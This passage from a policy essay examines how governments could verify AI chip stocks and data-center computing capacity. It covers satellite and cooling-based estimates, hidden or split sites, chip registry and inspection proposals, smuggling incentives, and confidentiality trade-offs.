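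Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. This is an unusually good match, and Epoch AI had tuned its model using reference data. It expects 80% of its estimates of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. An estimate for a site with 140 megawatts of computing equipment could easily be from 100 to 196, so it wouldn't be precise enough to detect 25,000 undeclared chips at a site that had declared 100,000.

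Despite a large search, Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database of data centers covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest may be missing simply because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, but some large sites are also hard to recognize. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious external cooling and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

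Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts. The 15,000 missing chips would draw 25 megawatts in one building, but if they were split evenly among three, each building would draw only 8.4 megawatts, which is below that threshold. Officials may still find a small site through whistleblowers and sales records, though fewer people work there who could report it.

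A government could also put a site underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with the power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible under demanding conditions. Officials would be most likely to detect it during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and to disguise during construction, but they may be easier to detect once built.

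### Proposals for chip registries

Shavit proposes a directory that would follow each AI chip from the factory to its final owner. The chips would also occasionally save a record of the model they were training, so inspectors could check what a chip had done as well as where it was. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within a month, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of an assumed 10 million chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

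CNAS proposes a simpler registry of exported chips, run by BIS, the US export-control agency. For a stock of 10 million chips, BIS would need only about 5,000 inspections a year, because inspectors would look only for missing chips and would not try to detect losses of fewer than 10,000. Shavit's inspectors would have to find one of the chips used in a particular training run. At the speeds Shavit assumes, that run might use only about 1,300 chips for a month.

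To save money, owners would mail the selected chips to a US government office. The deadline would have to be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China. Most of the cost is staff, so CNAS estimates about $11 million a year for 500 inspections and only $12 million for 5,000. A few months earlier, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) had estimated less than $5 million for a similar program. These sums are small compared with the value of the chips.

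In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers hire private auditors accredited by BIS. This would let the government inspect more sites than its own staff could visit. But because the importers would choose and pay the auditors, the scheme would need safeguards like those tested in Gujarat.

Inspectors might not have to visit every chip. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by responding to servers around the world, since the response time limits how far away a chip can be. But if someone extracted a chip's secret key, another device could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, until chips are more secure, inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure none leave.

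Seven of the eight proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. The proposals cover monitoring known chips in more detail than finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first as dangerous models need fewer chips. Shavit also acknowledges that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to find these chips.

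Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they outline six largely independent ways to check how AI chips are being used, including sensors, whistleblower programs and staff interviews. A violator would have to defeat all six. But they expect states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it.

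Another objection is that an accurate registry might not achieve its purpose. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China's progress in AI, partly for reasons other than smuggling. If so, better location data would make the controls easier to enforce but not much more effective.

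### How chips differ from emissions and owners

Chips are easier to verify than past emissions or hidden owners, because an inspector can count them again and each serial number belongs to a physical object.

But a truck can take thousands of chips away the day after an inspection, so a yearly report, which is adequate for emissions, would be too infrequent for chips.

AI chips are valuable enough to give operators a reason both to track them and to misreport them. At about $25,000 each, the 15,000 missing chips would have cost $375 million, so the operator almost certainly has its own records of where they went. But smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, which would bring a profit of roughly $190–375 million. The maximum daily court penalty under the GHGRP is about the price of five chips. Such a penalty would deter a smuggler only if it applied to each chip or ran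 for a very long time.

Ownership is as much of a problem for chips as for companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of the most advanced models don't own the chips they use. A registry could therefore list every chip's owner correctly without showing who was training a model. It could also record who rents the chips, but that would help only if officials could find out who controlled the renters.

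More people would also have reason to want a compute registry kept secret. Cloud companies often keep their deals with AI developers confidential, and governments won't want to reveal the computing power available to their armed forces. A public list of sites could also help thieves and saboteurs. These are good reasons to keep much of the registry confidential, but doing so would keep out readers who find mistakes, such as the reporters who uncovered Boeing's chromium error, and officials would have to find such errors themselves.
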